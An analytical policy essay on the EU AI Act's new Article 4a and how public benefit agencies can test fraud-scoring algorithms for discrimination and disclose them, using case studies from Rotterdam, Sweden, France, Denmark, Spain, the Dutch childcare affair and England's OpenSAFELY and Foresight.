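Article 10(5) of the original AI Act created an EU-wide exception, but only for providers of high-risk systems, so a benefits agency that bought its claims model could not use it. The 2026 amendment replaced this paragraph with a new Article 4a. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council argue that bias can also come from the way a deployer uses a system, or from systems that are not high-risk, and give the example of tools that score applications for public permits. Article 4a therefore covers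 providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, as long as using sensitive data is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

An agency that uses sensitive data to check for bias must explain in its record of processing why synthetic, anonymised or other data would not be enough. It must replace names with codes, limit reuse, control and document access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. No other party may receive or access the data.

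The ban on access by others makes inspection harder, because an agency can test its own model but may not be able to give the same data to an independent auditor. A contractor working on the agency's behalf might not count as another party, but this is far from clear. The condition on other data probably means that an agency must try anonymous counts before it uses data on anyone's ethnic origin. If a statistics office can supply a table like the one for DUO, the agency would struggle to argue that it needs more.

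Article 4a has applied since the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. Providers of high-risk systems must examine training and test data for bias, but for benefits systems this duty doesn't start until December 2027. Until then, agencies and suppliers may test with sensitive data but don't have to. For deployers, and for systems that are not high-risk, the article states that it creates no duty to test.

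The exception also covers only AI, and the AI Act's recitals exclude systems that only apply rules written by people. It therefore probably would not cover the table of points DUO used in the student-grant case, although that table did as much harm as a trained model could have done. An agency with such a system still needs a national law or the help of a statistics office to check for discrimination using sensitive data.

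### Whether a wider exception is a good idea

American credit law is a useful comparison for the EU's choice because it requires mortgage lenders to record applicants' race but bars most other consumer lenders from doing so, except in voluntary self-tests (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2020, *Awareness in Practice*). The Federal Reserve considered lifting the ban in the 1990s but decided against it in 2003 because it believed that lenders who knew an applicant's race would use the information to discriminate. Supporters of lifting the ban replied that this had not happened with mortgages. Lending to minority and lower-income communities rose after the mortgage rules expanded in 1990, though Bogen and colleagues caution that the data may only have documented a change that was already under way.

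The Federal Reserve's worry is reasonable if the people who decide cases can see the data, but much less so if they can't. Gupta and colleagues recommend giving demographic data only to a separate office that measures disparities. For example, the Treasury's analysts could have the data, but the IRS staff who choose whom to audit could not. Article 4a requires access controls but not this separation.

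People may also stop cooperating if agencies ask them for sensitive data. American tax experts fear that a question about race on the tax form would lead some people not to file, even if auditors never saw the answer. Benefit claimants have similar reasons for distrust. If a question about ethnic origin deters someone from claiming disability support, the harm to that person outweighs the benefit of better statistics.

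Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that in January 2026 the EU's data-protection authorities supported the amendment's practical aims but warned against lowering the protection of personal data, and listed the wider exception among their key concerns.

On balance the exception seems worth having, because without it a deployer could be responsible for a discriminatory system and have no lawful way to test it. But it may change less than its supporters hope, because being allowed to test doesn't give an agency a reason to, and the agency may fear what it will find. Under the American rules on self-testing, authorities usually can't obtain the results of a lender's test, which encourages lenders to test but leaves outsiders no better informed. Article 4a doesn't require agencies to publish anything either.

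### Testing without a list of everyone's ethnic origin

An agency can measure differences between groups in several ways without adding ethnic origin to its own files.

| Method | Accuracy | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| A statistics office counts each group | High for the groups it records, poor for very small ones | Low: the office already holds the data and releases only counts |
| Inferring the group from name and address | A range for each group's rate; often wrong about individuals | Moderate: a guess about each person, made without asking |
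| Voluntary survey | Depends on who answers | Moderate: new sensitive data, but people can refuse |
| Encrypted computation | Exact for people who take part and answer truthfully | Low, unless the two organisations combine their data |
| Clustering without ethnic data | Finds people with high flag rates but not their origin | Almost none |

An agency should start with the statistics office if that office has the right register. This doesn't work everywhere. The IRS has told investigators that confidentiality law prevents it from acquiring demographic data from the Census Bureau, although the Treasury and the Bureau did agree on a limited exchange that produced figures on pandemic payments by race. An agency that relies on a statistics office must also decide in advance which counts it needs, because it can't go back to the individual records to answer new questions.

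#### Inferring race, and the US tax audits

Researchers who can't link records can estimate race from surnames and places of residence. In the postcode example, suppose the agency knows only that the minority makes up 20 per cent of claimants in the north and 80 per cent in the south. If the model treats both groups alike within each area, it flags 12 per cent of minority claims and 6 per cent of majority claims. But suppose flagging depends entirely on ethnic origin, for instance through the language of the form. The two rates then have to satisfy these equations:

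0.2 × minority rate + 0.8 × majority rate = 4%

0.8 × minority rate + 0.2 × majority rate = 14%

The solution is a flag rate of about 17.3 per cent for the minority and 0.7 per cent for the majority. The same area figures are therefore consistent with a gap of either 6 points or nearly 17. The gap could also be below 6 points if the model flags minority claimants less often than their neighbours.

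Because the IRS does not record race, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimated the disparity in audit rates as a range in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, even though it chose whom to audit without knowing anyone's race. Audits are rare, so the difference was small in absolute terms. It was 0.81 to 1.24 percentage points in an early version of the study, according to Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits*.

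More than three-quarters of the gap came from differences among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers whose claimants face more audits, according to Star Tribune's *Black Americans are much more likely to face tax audits, study finds*. Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, but this accounted for only a small part of the gap. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places* reports that Black taxpayers made 21 per cent of claims for the credit but faced 43 per cent of the audits of those claims. A Black claimant was therefore about 2.8 times as likely as another claimant to face an audit.

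Elzayn and colleagues traced much of this gap to the IRS's policy of giving finding overclaimed credits priority over finding other kinds of underpaid tax. If the IRS had looked for the largest total underpayment while auditing just as many people who claimed the credit, fewer of those audited would have been Black, and the audits would have uncovered more unpaid tax. The average audit would also have cost more, because more audits would have involved business income. The IRS could make this change without knowing anyone's race, but the researchers needed estimates of race and detailed tax data to identify it.

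Inference is much less reliable for decisions about individuals. Bogen and colleagues describe a settlement with Ally Financial, a car-loan company that regulators said had overcharged more than 230,000 minority borrowers. The regulator used surnames and addresses to decide who should receive compensation, and some white borrowers got cheques. The method may also become less accurate as marriage and housing patterns change. In the EU, an agency that inferred claimants' ethnic origin would probably still be processing special category data, because the Court of Justice has ruled that the category can include information that reveals such traits indirectly.

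#### Asking people

A voluntary survey lets people choose whether to disclose sensitive data, but the results can be misleading if the people who answer differ from those who don't. In the American farm programme, fewer than a third of recipients reported their race. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that minorities are often less likely to respond, partly because they trust the government less.

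In the postcode example, suppose that only 20 per cent of flagged minority claimants answer the survey, because a check has made them wary, while 40 per cent of all other claimants do. The survey then includes 120 flagged and 1,760 unflagged minority claimants, a flag rate of 6.4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the majority. The model looks almost fair, although it flags minority claimants twice as often. A larger survey with the same response rates would not correct the error.

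#### Splitting the answer between two organisations

*Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to check fairness without anyone reading people's answers. A simple version resembles the masks used in federated learning. Each claimant answers 1 if they belong to the minority and 0 if they belong to the majority. The claimant's computer picks a random number from 0 to 99 and sends it to an equality body. The computer then subtracts that number from the answer, adds 100 if the result is negative, and sends the final number to the agency.

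| Flagged claimant | Answer | Sent to the agency | Sent to the equality body |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 64 | 37 |
| B | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| C | 1 | 89 | 12 |
| Last two digits of the total | 2 | 73 | 29 |

Neither organisation can tell from its own column who belongs to the minority. When they add their totals, they get 102, and the last two digits show that two of the flagged claimants belong to it. Repeating this for all claimants gives the total number in the minority, which they need to calculate a rate.

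The full method uses far larger numbers and can also hide the model from the regulator. The regulator learns whether the model meets an agreed standard, for example that one group's acceptance rate is at least 80 per cent of the other's, and keeps a digital fingerprint of the approved model. If the agency secretly switches to another model, a claimant who challenges a decision can have the regulator check whether the approved model would have decided the same way, but the switch will go unnoticed if no one complains.

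The mathematical guarantee depends on both organisations following the procedure and not colluding. If they combined their columns, they could read every answer. People must also be willing to take part, so answers may be missing, as in a survey. The method may reassure some claimants who would not trust the agency alone, but they would have to understand it first.

The idea has had little visible effect on American agencies. Five years later, Gupta and colleagues identified six main ways those agencies obtained data on race, and encrypted computation was not among them. They consider such techniques important but unlikely to solve the whole problem, because the main obstacles they found were institutional.

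#### Doing without ethnic data altogether

Holstege and colleagues tested a method that needs no information on ethnic origin. It sorts people into clusters and identifies those that an algorithm treats unusually. In the 2014 student data, it found a cluster of 35,042 students, mostly in vocational education and living near their parents. Half of these students had a high-risk label, compared with 3 per cent in the lowest-risk cluster. Using the national statistics, the researchers estimated that 41 per cent of the students in the high-risk cluster and 10 per cent in the lowest-risk cluster had a non-European migration background.

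This success is less impressive than it looks, because the program sorted students by the same three variables that DUO had used to calculate the score and so was almost certain to find those with high scores. The statistics office provided the connection to migration background. Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for experts, and it could help an agency with hundreds of variables decide which groups to ask a statistics office about.

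An agency can also stop using profiles to choose whom to check. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that a Dutch state commission recommended this for all public services, because filtering people by postcode, education or income can easily introduce prohibited distinctions. Random checks select every group at about the same rate, and the agency doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. The Dutch minister called random checks "undoubtedly less effective" at catching misuse. If the profile predicts misuse at all, a random visit probably is less likely to catch it than a profile-based one.

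## Letting outside auditors and the public examine the system

An agency that has checked its own model for discrimination can usually keep the result private. Whether outsiders learn of a problem depends on what information they can obtain, and some have far more power to obtain it than others.

National audit offices and regulators can usually demand records, including those with personal data, but have to keep them confidential. Researchers need the agency's approval, but may then be able to work with individual files. Journalists, campaigners and citizens depend on freedom-of-information laws, which let an agency refuse on grounds such as privacy, security or trade secrets. They can also sue, though this can be awkward. Verboeket and van den Brink (2026), in *Netherlands*, explain that under Dutch law an authority's choice to use an algorithm is not itself a formal decision, so someone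 who objects to the system, rather than to its result in their own case, has to go to the civil courts.

Much of what the public knows about European benefit algorithms comes from journalists and campaigners, who have the weakest powers to inspect them. Their requests in five countries show what agencies refuse to release and why.

### Rotterdam, where the city cited privacy

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) describes how the newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked governments across Europe for the code, documentation and training data of similar models. Rotterdam was the only city to hand over the model itself.

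The city answered the first request with the source code, a list of the variables and their importance, its own performance evaluations and its handbook for data scientists. It released the model file after about a year of negotiation. By then the city had stopped using the model, so it no longer had to worry that people would learn to evade the model.

Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent the journalists a web page with a chart for each variable. The page's source code contained the real records behind the charts, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said this should not have happened and asked the journalists to delete the data. They kept it until publication, relying on the journalism exemptions in European data-protection law.

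The city's own evaluation had found the model only 50 per cent better at finding fraud than random selection. To test for discrimination, the journalists made two copies of the data, marked everyone in one as speaking poor Dutch and everyone in the other as speaking good Dutch, and ran the model on both. The model flagged people with poor Dutch 2.2 times as often. It was also more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as it was to flag a single Dutch man. The code included a script to test whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions.

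Much of this did not require anyone's personal data. An internal report described the model's poor performance, and the code contained the unused script. A chart of ages is enough to show that the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. The experiments needed the model and a realistic set of people to run it on. When the journalists repeated them with synthetic data, most results were similar, but in a simple comparison of the sexes, the model flagged women more often in the real data and men slightly more often in the synthetic data.

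The city also withheld the outcomes of its investigations on privacy grounds, so the journalists could not calculate error rates for each group. Privacy was a good reason to withhold individual outcomes, but the city could have counted the incorrect flags in each group and released the totals.

The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) notes that the first full public account of how the model worked came six years after its launch.

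### Sweden, where the agency feared gaming

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, used machine learning to choose which claims for temporary parental allowance to investigate. The allowance goes to parents who stay at home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* recounts three years of information requests, starting in October 2021, nearly all of which the agency rejected. It would not release the code or the variables, or even reveal how many people the model had flagged, because it thought this would help fraudsters. The Dutch ministry behind SyRI had given a similar reason, according to AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens*. When the journalists, as an experiment, asked the Swedish agency for figures it had already published in its annual reports, it told them the figures were confidential.

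The data came from ISF, the public body that supervises the agency. ISF had criticised the model in a 2018 report, and it released the dataset behind that report although the agency had refused to release the same data. The dataset covers 6,129 people investigated in 2017, of whom the model had selected 5,082 and the agency had picked 1,047 at random. It also shows whether each investigation found a mistake, information that Rotterdam withheld.

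ISF protected the people in the data by removing their identities and supplying five separate versions, each with one characteristic, such as sex or income. The journalists could still do a useful audit, but because the versions could not be combined, they could not examine how the model treated women with a foreign background, for example.

Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women as men, although the random sample showed that women did not make more mistakes. It was about 2.5 times as likely to select people with a foreign background as other people. Among people who had made no mistake, it wrongly flagged those with a foreign background 2.4 times as often. Yet its flags were 1.2 times more likely to be correct for this group. The public needs both of these last two figures to debate the model, because a campaigner could cite the first to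 attack it and an agency could cite the second to defend it.

The journalists also obtained a description of the agency's fairness test. A group fails the first step only if its share of the people selected is at least double or at most half its share of a random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. A group that makes up 20 per cent of claimants could therefore make up 39 per cent of those selected and still pass, although its members would be about 2.6 times as likely as others to face an investigation. The agency applies the second step only to groups that fail the first.

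The fear of gaming is reasonable for some details, such as the exact amount that triggers a check. It doesn't justify withholding results by sex or country of birth, because a fraudster can't use those results to avoid a check. Lighthouse Reports raised this with the agency, which declined to explain how the results could help anyone evade investigation.

#### What the regulator did

Sweden's data-protection authority, IMY, had powers that the journalists lacked. IMY's *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, the letter that opened its inquiry, cites the Lighthouse Reports article as one reason for it. According to IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), the inquiry began in June 2025 and asked how the agency used personal data to select claims. In September the agency replied that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier and had no current plans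 to use it again. IMY closed the case in November because the processing it had meant to examine had ended.

The inquiry may well have helped end the model's use. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* reports that the suspension followed IMY's intervention. But IMY did not decide whether the model had been lawful, and its two-page decision does not list the model's variables. An agency can therefore end an examination by switching off the system, even though the people it has already investigated may still want to know why it chose them. Zaccour and colleagues add that data-protection authorities may have the legal power to audit algorithms but lack the resources, and typically choose other kinds of investigation.

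### France, where the agency published its code

France's family benefits fund, CNAF, calculates a risk score for more than 13 million households every month. La Quadrature du Net (2022) asked the fund for the statistical tables of every version of the model, the length of time it kept the scores, and the names of the companies that had helped build the model. The fund released older versions, which the group analysed publicly in 2023, but kept the current one secret. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) lists having a low income, being unemployed and receiving disability benefits among the factors that raise a score. The group and 14 other organisations took the fund to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in 2024, and ten more have since joined them.

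On 15 January 2026 the fund published the code of a new version, which it had begun using that month. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court brief by the plaintiffs, notes that five days later the fund was still defending the code's secrecy in court. The plaintiffs had also asked for the previous version, but had received no reply when they filed the brief. The fund had used that version since late 2019 to help choose which households to check, so its code matters most to people who have already been checked. The concern that people will game the system is also much weaker for a version no longer in use.

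CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) is a good example of how much an agency can disclose. It explains that the fund trained the model on 12,000 randomly selected files to predict overpayments of at least €600 lasting at least six months. The fund chose logistic regression, a simple statistical method, partly because people can understand the result. One part of the model, with 17 variables, covers the period before the government began filling in income declarations automatically, and the other, with 11, covers the period after. The fund left out sex, address and nationality.

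The note gives an odds ratio for each variable. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio shows how much a characteristic multiplies them. In the first part of the model, receiving more than €250 a month in in-work benefit has an odds ratio of 2.7, a partner without a job 1.3, and a student child 1.5. Suppose a household without these characteristics has a 5 per cent risk of a large overpayment, or odds of 0.053. For an otherwise identical household with all three, the odds are:

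0.053 × 2.7 × 1.3 × 1.5 = 0.28

This corresponds to a risk of about 22 per cent. Anyone can repeat the calculation for their own household or an invented one without any claimant losing privacy. The note also shows how common each characteristic was in the sample and how many of the files with that characteristic contained a large overpayment. Even a category with 2 per cent of the sample contains about 240 households, so these figures identify nobody.

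The fund even published a detail that a cheat could use. If a claimant has lowered the pre-filled income in at least two declarations by an average of more than €150 a month, and nobody has verified the changes, the odds rise by a factor of 2.9. A cheat could keep the average just below €150. CNAF evidently accepted that risk, which makes it harder for other agencies to argue that they can't disclose anything.

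The section on indirect discrimination is much less detailed. It states that the fund examined which groups were over-represented among the highest scores and found its criteria justified, but it gives no figures for those groups. The plaintiffs, some of whom sit on the fund's ethics committee, obtained such figures from an internal study that the fund had shared with the committee. The study compared all recipients in 2024 with the 5 per cent who had the highest scores. La Quadrature du Net reports that recipients of several means-tested benefits were over-represented in this group under both the old and new versions of the system, and that the fund told the court its own study was not reliable.

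CNAF argues that a model for finding errors in means-tested benefits has to consider income. It adds that the model targets households with no income less often than random checks would. Outsiders can't settle this dispute from the published code because, as with the Dutch student-grant score, they need group totals to see whom the model affects. In January 2026, the plaintiffs expected a public hearing that spring.

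### Denmark and Spain, where suppliers, copyright and security came in

Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) examines the fraud controls of Udbetaling Danmark, which pays most Danish benefits. Amnesty says it asked for a joint audit and full access to code and data. It says the agency and ATP, the pension institution that administers it, refused both requests but supplied redacted documents on the design of some systems. Fortune's *Denmark renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024) reports that Amnesty could examine four of about 60 algorithms. When Amnesty approached the supplier NNIT, the company declined to discuss its contract, citing confidentiality obligations, according to an article published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

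Amnesty concluded that the system discriminates based on national origin and migration status, partly because some models use citizenship. The agency replied that citizenship is not sensitive personal data. Without access to the code or records, Amnesty could criticise the choice of variables but couldn't measure how often the models wrongly flagged foreign citizens. The agency could have published those figures without revealing anything about any individual or about NNIT's contract.

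The dispute in Spain concerned BOSCO, a program that decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. BOSCO applies rules written by people, not learned from data. Civio, a Spanish transparency organisation, concluded that BOSCO was refusing some people who were entitled to the discount, and in 2018 asked for the technical specification, the test results and the source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the government to release the specification and the tests but accepted that copyright protected the code. Two courts agreed that the code could stay secret. In September 2025 the Supreme Court overruled them and ordered the government to give Civio access to the code.

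The state had relied mainly on copyright and public security. It argued that attackers could use the code to find weaknesses in a program that handles sensitive data about applicants. This made privacy part of the security argument, but the code contains no applicant's details. An agency can also fix a weakness, or withhold passwords and network addresses, without hiding the rules that decide who gets help.

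### What could have been released without personal data

Among the cases where the agencies' reasons are on record, only Rotterdam withheld material mainly on privacy grounds, and it did so only for the training records and the outcomes.

| Material | Personal data in it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Code and written rules | None, unless someone has pasted in examples | Rotterdam and France released it; Spain's Supreme Court ordered its release; Sweden and Denmark refused |
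| Variables and weights of a simple model | Practically none | France published them |
| File of a complex model | Possibly traces of the training data | Rotterdam released it |
| Totals for each group | None if the groups are large enough | Often missing, even when the agency released the code |
| Individual records and outcomes | Yes | Rotterdam refused; Sweden's supervisory body released them without names |

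Only the complex model is difficult to release. Rotterdam's model combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, and the training set contained only about 12,700 people. A few branches might describe one unusual person closely enough for an acquaintance to guess that this person was in the data. An agency can test for this before releasing such a model and, if the risk is too high, let researchers query it on the agency's own machines.

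Removing the names from individual records is often not enough to anonymise them. Rotterdam's accidental release contained hundreds of details about each person, including caseworkers' comments, and a neighbour might recognise someone from a few of them. The city was right to refuse to send these records out, but it could have let approved people analyse them where they were held.

### How researchers can analyse records they cannot take away

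England has done this on a large scale with health data. OpenSAFELY, which the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute runs for the National Health Service, began in 2020 as a way to study Covid-19. It lets approved researchers run code on health records without seeing them, whereas most secure research environments let researchers log in and look at records with the names removed.

A researcher first describes the variables the study needs. The software creates random dummy records with the same structure, and the researcher uses these to write and debug the analysis. The finished code then runs in the data centres of the companies that already store family doctors' patient records, and a public website logs each run. The researcher can look at the resulting tables inside the system, but can take them away only after trained staff have checked that they reveal nothing about individuals.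 The staff may ask the researcher to round the numbers or remove very small counts.

OpenSAFELY's first large study covered more than 17 million adults, and the system now covers the records of nearly everyone registered with a family doctor in England. Britain has kept most of the GDPR since leaving the EU, so such data-protection law is compatible with detailed research on some of the most sensitive records a state holds. But OpenSAFELY needed specific legal support. It started under emergency rules for the pandemic, and for its first five years researchers could use it only for work related to Covid-19.

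Under this design, researchers also can't read through a few files to understand why a result looks odd, or use doctors' free-text notes. Checking the outputs takes staff and time. The public log shows what researchers ran, but a reader needs some programming skill to learn much from it.

#### Auditing the benefits model this way

To let researchers audit its claims model in this way, the benefits agency would need a table with one row per claim, containing the variables, the score, whether a caseworker checked the claim, and what the check found. The table would need to include and mark the randomly checked claims, because reliable error rates depend on them. A statistics office could add each claimant's origin inside the environment, if the law permits. The environment should also contain the model, so that researchers can change one variable and score the claims again, as the journalists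 did in Rotterdam.

The agency's lawyers would have to find a legal basis for all of this. As with testing a bought model, that should be easier than finding one for training. If the social-security statute is unclear, legislators could add a sentence on independent evaluation.

The harder problem is keeping the review independent of the agency. An agency that approves the projects and checks the outputs can block an embarrassing result by calling it a privacy risk. Another body, such as the statistics office, should therefore do both, and should be able to refuse an output only if it could identify someone. A public log of analyses also makes it harder to hide a finding, since anyone can see that a researcher compared flag rates by nationality and ask for the result.

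Publishing the audit code could reveal variables that the agency wants to keep secret. In that case, the log could show the audit's purpose and date immediately and its code later, for instance once the agency has replaced the model.

A small agency could hardly justify building such a system for one model with forty variables. It could use an environment that a statistics office or health service already runs, or share one with other benefit agencies. Rounding or removing small counts also limits what researchers can learn about small groups. If the checkers remove all counts below ten, the results will omit a group of 60 claimants with nine flags, even though 15 per cent of the group was flagged.

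### What a national audit office can inspect

A national audit office can normally demand documents, interview staff and see the records it needs, including confidential ones, without waiting for the agency to build anything, though its legal powers differ between countries. The joint guidance *Auditing machine learning algorithms* shows what the audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom think an inspection should cover.

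Under the guidance, auditors first examine how the agency managed the project, including what the model was for, who was responsible for it, and whether the agency understood what its developers or supplier had built. They then check the quality of the data, whether the agency was allowed to use it, and how the developers chose, trained and tested the model. They also look at the model in daily use, since a model that worked well in tests can get worse when the benefit rules or the claimants change. The guidance lists questions to ask and suggests who should answer them, from the project's owner to its developers.

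Auditors can often learn from documents alone that nobody tested a model for discrimination. To find out whether it discriminates, they may have to read the code, rerun the model or retrain it on the agency's data. They can do this on the agency's computers if the records are too sensitive to copy. In the benefits case, they could compare the version in use with the one the agency approved, recalculate the confusion matrices, and see which flagged claims the caseworkers decided not to check.

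The Netherlands Court of Audit has applied such methods. In 2022 it reported on nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies and found that only three met all its basic requirements. The French audit office's review of the family benefits system is narrower. CNAF says that when the office certifies the fund's accounts, it looks closely at whether the random sample of files is representative and whether staff followed the rules for checking them. The fund trains its model on this sample, so the financial audit also provides some assurance about the training data.

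Audit offices choose their own subjects and may look at a given model once in ten years, or never. They need data scientists but must compete for them with agencies and companies. If a supplier holds the code, the audit office may have no legal power to demand it, so the agency should write access for the office into the contract. Agencies should also keep every version of a model they have used, with its settings and test results, so that auditors can examine it later. This usually requires storing little or no personal data.

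### A tiered disclosure plan

The benefits agency could decide before launch what each group of outsiders will get.

| Who | What they get | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Purpose, legal basis and impact assessment; code, variables and weights; how many people the model flags; a confusion matrix for each large group; earlier versions | Published at launch, with results updated every year; small counts removed or noise added |
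| Approved researchers | Individual claims with scores, outcomes and group; the ability to run the model | Inside a secure research environment, with a public log and independent checks of the outputs |
| Audit office and regulators | Everything, including exact thresholds that people could exploit, security tests, the supplier's secrets and the original files | In confidence, but with freedom to publish their conclusions |

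The plan puts almost everything without personal data in the public tier, and the agency would have to justify each exception. It could withhold a threshold like the French €150 if it can explain how a claimant would exploit it. The agency should publish whatever it withheld when it retires the model. If a supplier objects to publishing its code, the agency can require it to allow publication of the variables and the group results and to open the code to auditors, but these requirements have to be in the tender.

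If the agency can't do everything at once, it should publish results by group first. An outsider can learn more about discrimination from a few accurate tables than from thousands of lines of code, and the tables cost less to produce. The agency should also report how many random checks the results are based on.

When an agency refuses a request, it should give a reason for each item it withholds. Under that rule, Rotterdam could have cited privacy to withhold its training records, but it would still have had to explain why it could not supply error rates for men and women.

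## Weighing lost oversight against the privacy gained

Rotterdam protected welfare recipients' privacy by withholding its training records, but this also made it harder for outsiders to measure how the model treated them. Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on what harm data protection prevents. The Dutch childcare benefits affair is one of the best-documented European examples of that harm.

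### Nationality data in the childcare benefits affair

A benefits office in the Dutch tax administration helps about 583,000 households pay for childcare. For years it wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters and demanded money back. The Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated one part of the affair, the office's use of applicants' nationality, in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020). Its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) imposed fines totalling €2.75 million.

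The authority imposed €750,000 of this because the office kept data it did not need. A Dutch parent's second nationality does not affect eligibility, but the office stored it from January 2014 to June 2020. In May 2018 its system listed 1.4 million people as dual nationals. The authority had advised the government in 2012 to stop this kind of processing.

Another €1 million concerned a self-learning model, which the office had trained on correct and incorrect applications. Each month the model scored all applications on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare centre, and staff checked the 100 with the highest scores. From at least March 2016 until October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The authority accepted that the office had a public task laid down in law, but found that the indicator was discriminatory and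 not necessary for that task. Legal residence would have been a better indicator of entitlement and less intrusive.

The last €1 million was for using nationality to look for organised fraud. In 2014, for example, staff requested data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for an allowance since the start of 2013. The list included 6,074 people who had applied for childcare allowance. The authority found nothing in the search results to support the office's view that nationality helped detect fraud.

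According to the fine decision, the unnecessary use of nationality put applicants at greater risk of being wrongly treated as fraudsters. Some households had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and many people had serious financial problems for years. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021 (Clifford Chance, *Dutch government fraud scandal leads to record breaking GDPR fine*, 2022).

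In 2022 the authority fined the tax administration another €3.7 million for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The list had 270,000 people on it, according to the Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'* reports that the list had no statutory basis and that much of the data was wrong.

Bad data practices were only part of the cause. The model sent staff 100 applications a month, or about 3,000 in the period when it is known to have used nationality. More than half a million households received the allowance each year. The national ombudsman criticised the office's approach as disproportionately harsh in 2017, and a government advisory committee concluded that the office had deliberately overstepped the limits of enforcement. Removing nationality from every system would not have changed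 the rules that made parents repay such large sums.

#### How the authority found out

The office had built its own model and could have examined every part of it. The May 2018 scorecard listed nationality as a separate item, worth 8 points or minus 1. But the caseworkers who checked the applications could not see why the model had picked them, and outsiders knew even less. In July 2017 the tax administration told the authority that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks, and it corrected this only in April 2019. The authority discovered the facts by using its powers under data-protection law to visit twice, inspect the office's systems, question staff and demand eight scorecards.

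Data protection also provided an excuse for destroying evidence. An employee had deleted the searches for organised fraud, citing GDPR guidelines, so the authority could not establish whether the office had carried out its plan to count applications by nationality every month. One result, a table of totals for each nationality, survived in another employee's files. It contained little or no personal data, so the GDPR was a poor reason to delete it.

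### Foresight and the records of 57 million patients

The dispute over Foresight, an English health model, was about possible harm, since nobody reported that any patient had been harmed. Foresight learns from the sequence of events in medical records to predict what will happen to a patient next. The British Heart Foundation's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* reports that the researchers hope the model could show where early treatment would save lives.

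Researchers at two London universities trained the model on de-identified data from about 57 million people, inside a secure research environment run by the National Health Service in England. The web magazine DESIblitz reports that the data covered 10 billion health events from 2018 to 2023, and that the researchers started from Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta.

Family doctors are controllers of their patients' records. According to Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns*, their professional bodies had not known that NHS England was using data collected for Covid-19 research to train an AI model, Foresight. A joint committee of doctors called for a pause and asked NHS England to refer itself to the data-protection regulator (Royal College of General Practitioners, 2025). ICT&health's *Foresight revolutionaire AI of privacy debacle* reports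 that the researchers had restricted Foresight to Covid-19 studies and believed that pandemic-era exemptions covered this. NHS England paused the project in June 2025, and its *Foresight AI case study* still described it as paused in July 2026.

The doctors objected mainly on grounds of purpose limitation, because they had agreed to share the data for one use and later learned of another. Better security would not have addressed this objection, but a clearer legal basis and earlier consultation might have.

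The risk of a leak is harder to judge. In the bank-data competition described earlier, attackers could identify some of the records used for training. The same attack on Foresight would reveal almost nothing, because nearly everyone in England is in the training data. It would be more serious if the model reproduced parts of someone's history, as large language models sometimes repeat rare passages of their training text word for word. Someone who knew the dates of a neighbour's operation and two hospital stays could enter them and see whether the model added a psychiatric diagnosis. But even a plausible diagnosis might be a guess based on similar patients, so the attacker would not know whether it was true.

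Keeping the model inside the secure environment reduces this risk, since only approved people can query it, but it also prevents the public from testing the model. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a model trained on the medical histories of a whole country, as long as independent researchers are given access.

### Measured and inferred benefits

Some of the benefits of data protection can be counted. In June 2019 the Dutch office decided to stop searching by nationality. That summer, a few months after the authority's first visit, it began removing the dual nationalities. It had removed 92 per cent of them by January 2020 and the rest by the end of June. The timing suggests that the investigation prompted both changes, though the affair was also in the news by then.

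The law deserves less credit for the change to the model. The office dropped the nationality indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped predict errors. If the indicator had still been useful, the office might well have kept it until the authority objected.

Other benefits are inferred. Nobody knows how many parents avoided a false accusation because the searches stopped, or how many patients would have told their doctor less if Foresight had continued. The harm from pausing Foresight is also unknown, since no one had yet shown that it could save lives.

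Estimates of lost oversight have the same weakness. Simulations have measured how much less accurate an audit becomes when its data are poorer, but nobody has counted the people whom agencies wrongly flagged because auditors could not get better data. Any claim that one loss is clearly larger than the other across all public agencies is therefore a guess. The two losses are easier to compare for a particular system.

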